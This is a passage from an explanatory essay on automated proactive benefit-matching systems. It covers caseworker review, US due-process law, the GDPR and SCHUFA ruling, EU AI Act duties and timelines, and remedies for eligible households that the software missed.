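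Proactive matching poses a more basic difficulty because reviewers usually see only the people the system selected. In the town from the first section, the system selected 180 households, 150 of which qualified, and missed another 50 that qualified. Suppose a caseworker checks the 180, rightly removes 24 of the 30 that don't qualify and wrongly removes 6 that do. The agency's usual measure, the inclusion rate, improves from 17% to 4%, but the exclusion rate rises from 25% to 28% because 6 more eligible households go without.

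### What caseworkers need

A reviewer also needs time. If software lets an office send her 80 cases in a seven-hour day instead of 20, her time per case drops from 21 minutes to about five. She will probably agree with the software more often, whatever its accuracy. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban therefore want staffing to grow with the number of automated decisions, which would offset some of the savings agencies hope for. They add that agencies would often do more good by spending money on staff than on a chatbot that can't answer questions about people's own cases.

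The evidence for caseworkers is stronger when they help people claim than when they check a machine's output. Phone help in Pennsylvania more than doubled the effect of a letter, and enrolment fell in Indiana after IBM replaced local caseworkers with call centres. Staff can also ask about things that aren't in any record, such as who actually looks after Leo.

Hiring human reviewers takes time. During the pandemic, one American state estimated that its unemployment office needed at least three times its usual staff, but staffing grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021 (Ho, Martin and colleagues, *Evaluation as Due Process*, 2025). An agency that waits for enough reviewers in a crisis may leave people unpaid for months, so some automation is hard to avoid.

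### The right to a hearing in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the leading American case, New York residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or planned to. The Supreme Court ruled that the state must hold a hearing before it ends payments, because a poor person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits for a decision. Justice Brennan wrote that public assistance was "not mere charity". The recipient must get notice with reasons and a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and an impartial official must decide the case and explain the result.

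Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't weigh a risk of error it has never measured, so due process should require it to test its systems. They doubt that a few plaintiffs can police decisions about thousands of people. Michigan's automated fraud detection accused nearly 40,000 people claiming unemployment benefits, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Individual hearings would have had to correct about 37,000 errors.

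*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution gives applicants the same protection, although most lower courts that have considered the question have held that it does. Under Medicaid law, anyone whose claim a state denies or fails to decide promptly is entitled to a hearing. Joan has made no claim, so neither rule helps her much. Ho and colleagues' argument could help her if courts accepted it and extended it from claims to the search for claimants, which would be a considerable step.

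### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A national law, such as a benefits law, can authorise such decisions but must include suitable safeguards.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on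 it, since otherwise neither company would owe her an explanation of how it was calculated.

By the same reasoning, a contractor's eligibility score could count as a decision if benefit officials nearly always follow it. The law is unsettled on whether a low score also counts when it means that a person gets no letter. The woman in the SCHUFA case had applied for a loan and been refused. An agency could argue that Joan has lost nothing, because she can still apply. That argument is much weaker if only people on the list can get the money.

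The GDPR also lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them and, where it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, for meaningful information about the logic behind them. This is one of the few rights Joan could use without first being refused a benefit. If she asked, she might discover the outdated tax return, but people rarely ask an agency why it hasn't written to them.

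### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also include systems used to refuse a benefit, although the law's wording doesn't mention refusal. The harms listed in the guidelines include wrongly judging someone ineligible and putting them in a lower-priority group.

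The risk classification of a proactive matching system depends on whether it checks eligibility. For example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a system that invites people to cancer screening as high-risk if it also evaluates who is eligible. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude people. A system that uses anonymised data to match people with services and pre-fill their applications is not high-risk either.

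On that reading, a system that tests Joan's income before deciding whether to write to her is probably high-risk. So is one that ranks households for a limited number of visits, since it sets priorities. An agency might describe such a system as merely identifying need, so the guidelines will have to be firm about what the results are used for. Having an official make the final decision doesn't change the classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains.

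One larger gap is that the guidelines leave out tax remission, so the high-risk rules may not apply to a system that finds families due a tax reduction, even if the money matters just as much to them. The other is that the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It probably wouldn't cover Norway's child benefit check or the miscoded "parent" rule that excluded Joan.

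Where the high-risk duties do apply, an authority must assign oversight to people with the training and power to overrule the system. Before first use, it must assess the effects on people's rights, including who could be harmed and how they can complain. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If that duty covers everyone a matching system assesses, Joan might be entitled to learn that it had assessed her, though nobody has yet tested that reading.

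Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers only someone "subject to a decision" that significantly affects them, which again raises the problem of non-selection. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the right also applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation.

None of the main duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted in July moved the date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027, according to EUR-Lex. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, or less time if they change the design significantly. An agency that launches a system next year could therefore run it for more than three years before the duties apply.

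Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies benefit systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A claimant who relied on Article 86 today would have to persuade a court that it already covers benefit systems.

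### Making one complaint help everyone

Suppose Joan does find out, complains and wins. Forty households like hers in the town were missed because of the same line of code. If each has a 2% chance of noticing and complaining, there is a 55% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). An agency that corrects only the files of people who complain would help, on average, 0.8 of the 40 households. If it searches for the others after the first successful complaint, the average rises to about 22.

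Britain has shown that such a search is possible. From 2011, DWP moved people from older incapacity benefits to Employment and Support Allowance. It often assessed them only for the version based on past contributions, without checking whether a low income entitled them to more. Those who were owed more were missed in much the same way as Joan, and many did not know anything was wrong. The department eventually reviewed about 600,000 cases and paid roughly £600 million to about 118,000 people, an average of around £5,000 each.

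The search began years after the first signs of the error, and the department at first planned to pay arrears only from October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue. British law limits how far back other people can benefit from a ruling that one person wins. After the charity Child Poverty Action Group brought a legal challenge, ministers agreed in 2018 to pay arrears from the date of each person's transfer. Publishing a ruling therefore isn't enough if other people can't claim for the years before it.

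Published rulings can help people who never appealed. The Dutch Council of State's 2019 decision changed the rule for every parent, while the unpublished Robodebt decisions helped only those who appealed.

Group complaints can bring a shared error before a court without each person having to prove it separately, and they have led to general remedies in Arkansas and Australia. But they normally need at least one person who knows she has lost something. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the authority that enforces it, so a carers' charity wouldn't need a client with a refusal letter. The amended text on EUR-Lex also lets equality bodies obtain documents about a system through that authority. Both powers are too new to have a record in benefits cases.

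There is better evidence for an open application route. Thousands of Norwegian parents whom the automatic child benefit route skipped still got the money by applying. Each manual approval also identifies a case that the system missed, at no extra cost. If an agency recorded why the system missed each case, it could spot an excluded group, such as foster parents, without waiting for an appeal. It would still miss people who never apply.

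Notifying households that weren't selected could reach some of those wrongly excluded. In the example town, the agency would write to all 820 households it didn't select, saying that it couldn't confirm their eligibility and that they may still apply. If each letter costs €1, each application costs €50 to process, and 10% of the 50 eligible households and 5% of the 770 others apply, the agency would spend about €3,000 to find five eligible families, or €600 each. That equals 15 weeks of Joan's benefit, so the letters could be worthwhile for a lasting entitlement. Writing only to households with a failed match or missing income would be cheaper.

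No trial appears to have tested such a notice. The nearest evidence is from ordinary letters encouraging people to claim benefits, which raised take-up in Pennsylvania and Belgium but not in California. A badly worded notice could do harm, because a family might read "we did not select you" as a refusal.

Provisional payment is well established for people who are losing a benefit. SNAP and Medicaid generally continue benefits for someone who appeals promptly, although she may have to repay them if she loses. This doesn't help Joan, who has no payment to continue. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest presuming that applicants qualify whenever an agency can't review its system's decisions in time. That would have helped for much of 2020, when more than a third of people claiming American unemployment benefits waited over a month. But Ho and colleagues note that an estimated $100 billion of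 the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic was fraudulent. A blanket presumption would therefore be risky where an agency can't confirm who is applying. The risk is smaller for someone like Joan, whose identity and income are already on file.

| Design | What it could do for people the system missed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Open application route** | Lets them claim, and shows the agency whom it missed | Norwegian operating records |
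| **Search for similar cases** | Finds people who never complained | British reviews of past underpayments |
| **Group complaints** | Brings a shared error to court | Court cases, mostly about people who had lost a benefit |
| **Published rulings** | Lets others rely on one person's win | Dutch and Australian experience, with no controlled comparison |
| **Payment during an appeal** | Little, unless it extends to new applicants | Long-standing practice for existing recipients |
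| **Presumed approval when review is late** | Prevents long waits after they apply | Proposed as a general rule |
| **Notice of non-selection** | Tells them that they can still apply | Proposed, with indirect evidence from take-up letters |

An agency can search for similar cases only if the reason for the wrongful exclusion shows up in its records. It can list every household where a child lives with someone other than a parent, and it can look for names that almost match. But a search won't find people who work for cash and appear in no database, even if many others like them win appeals.
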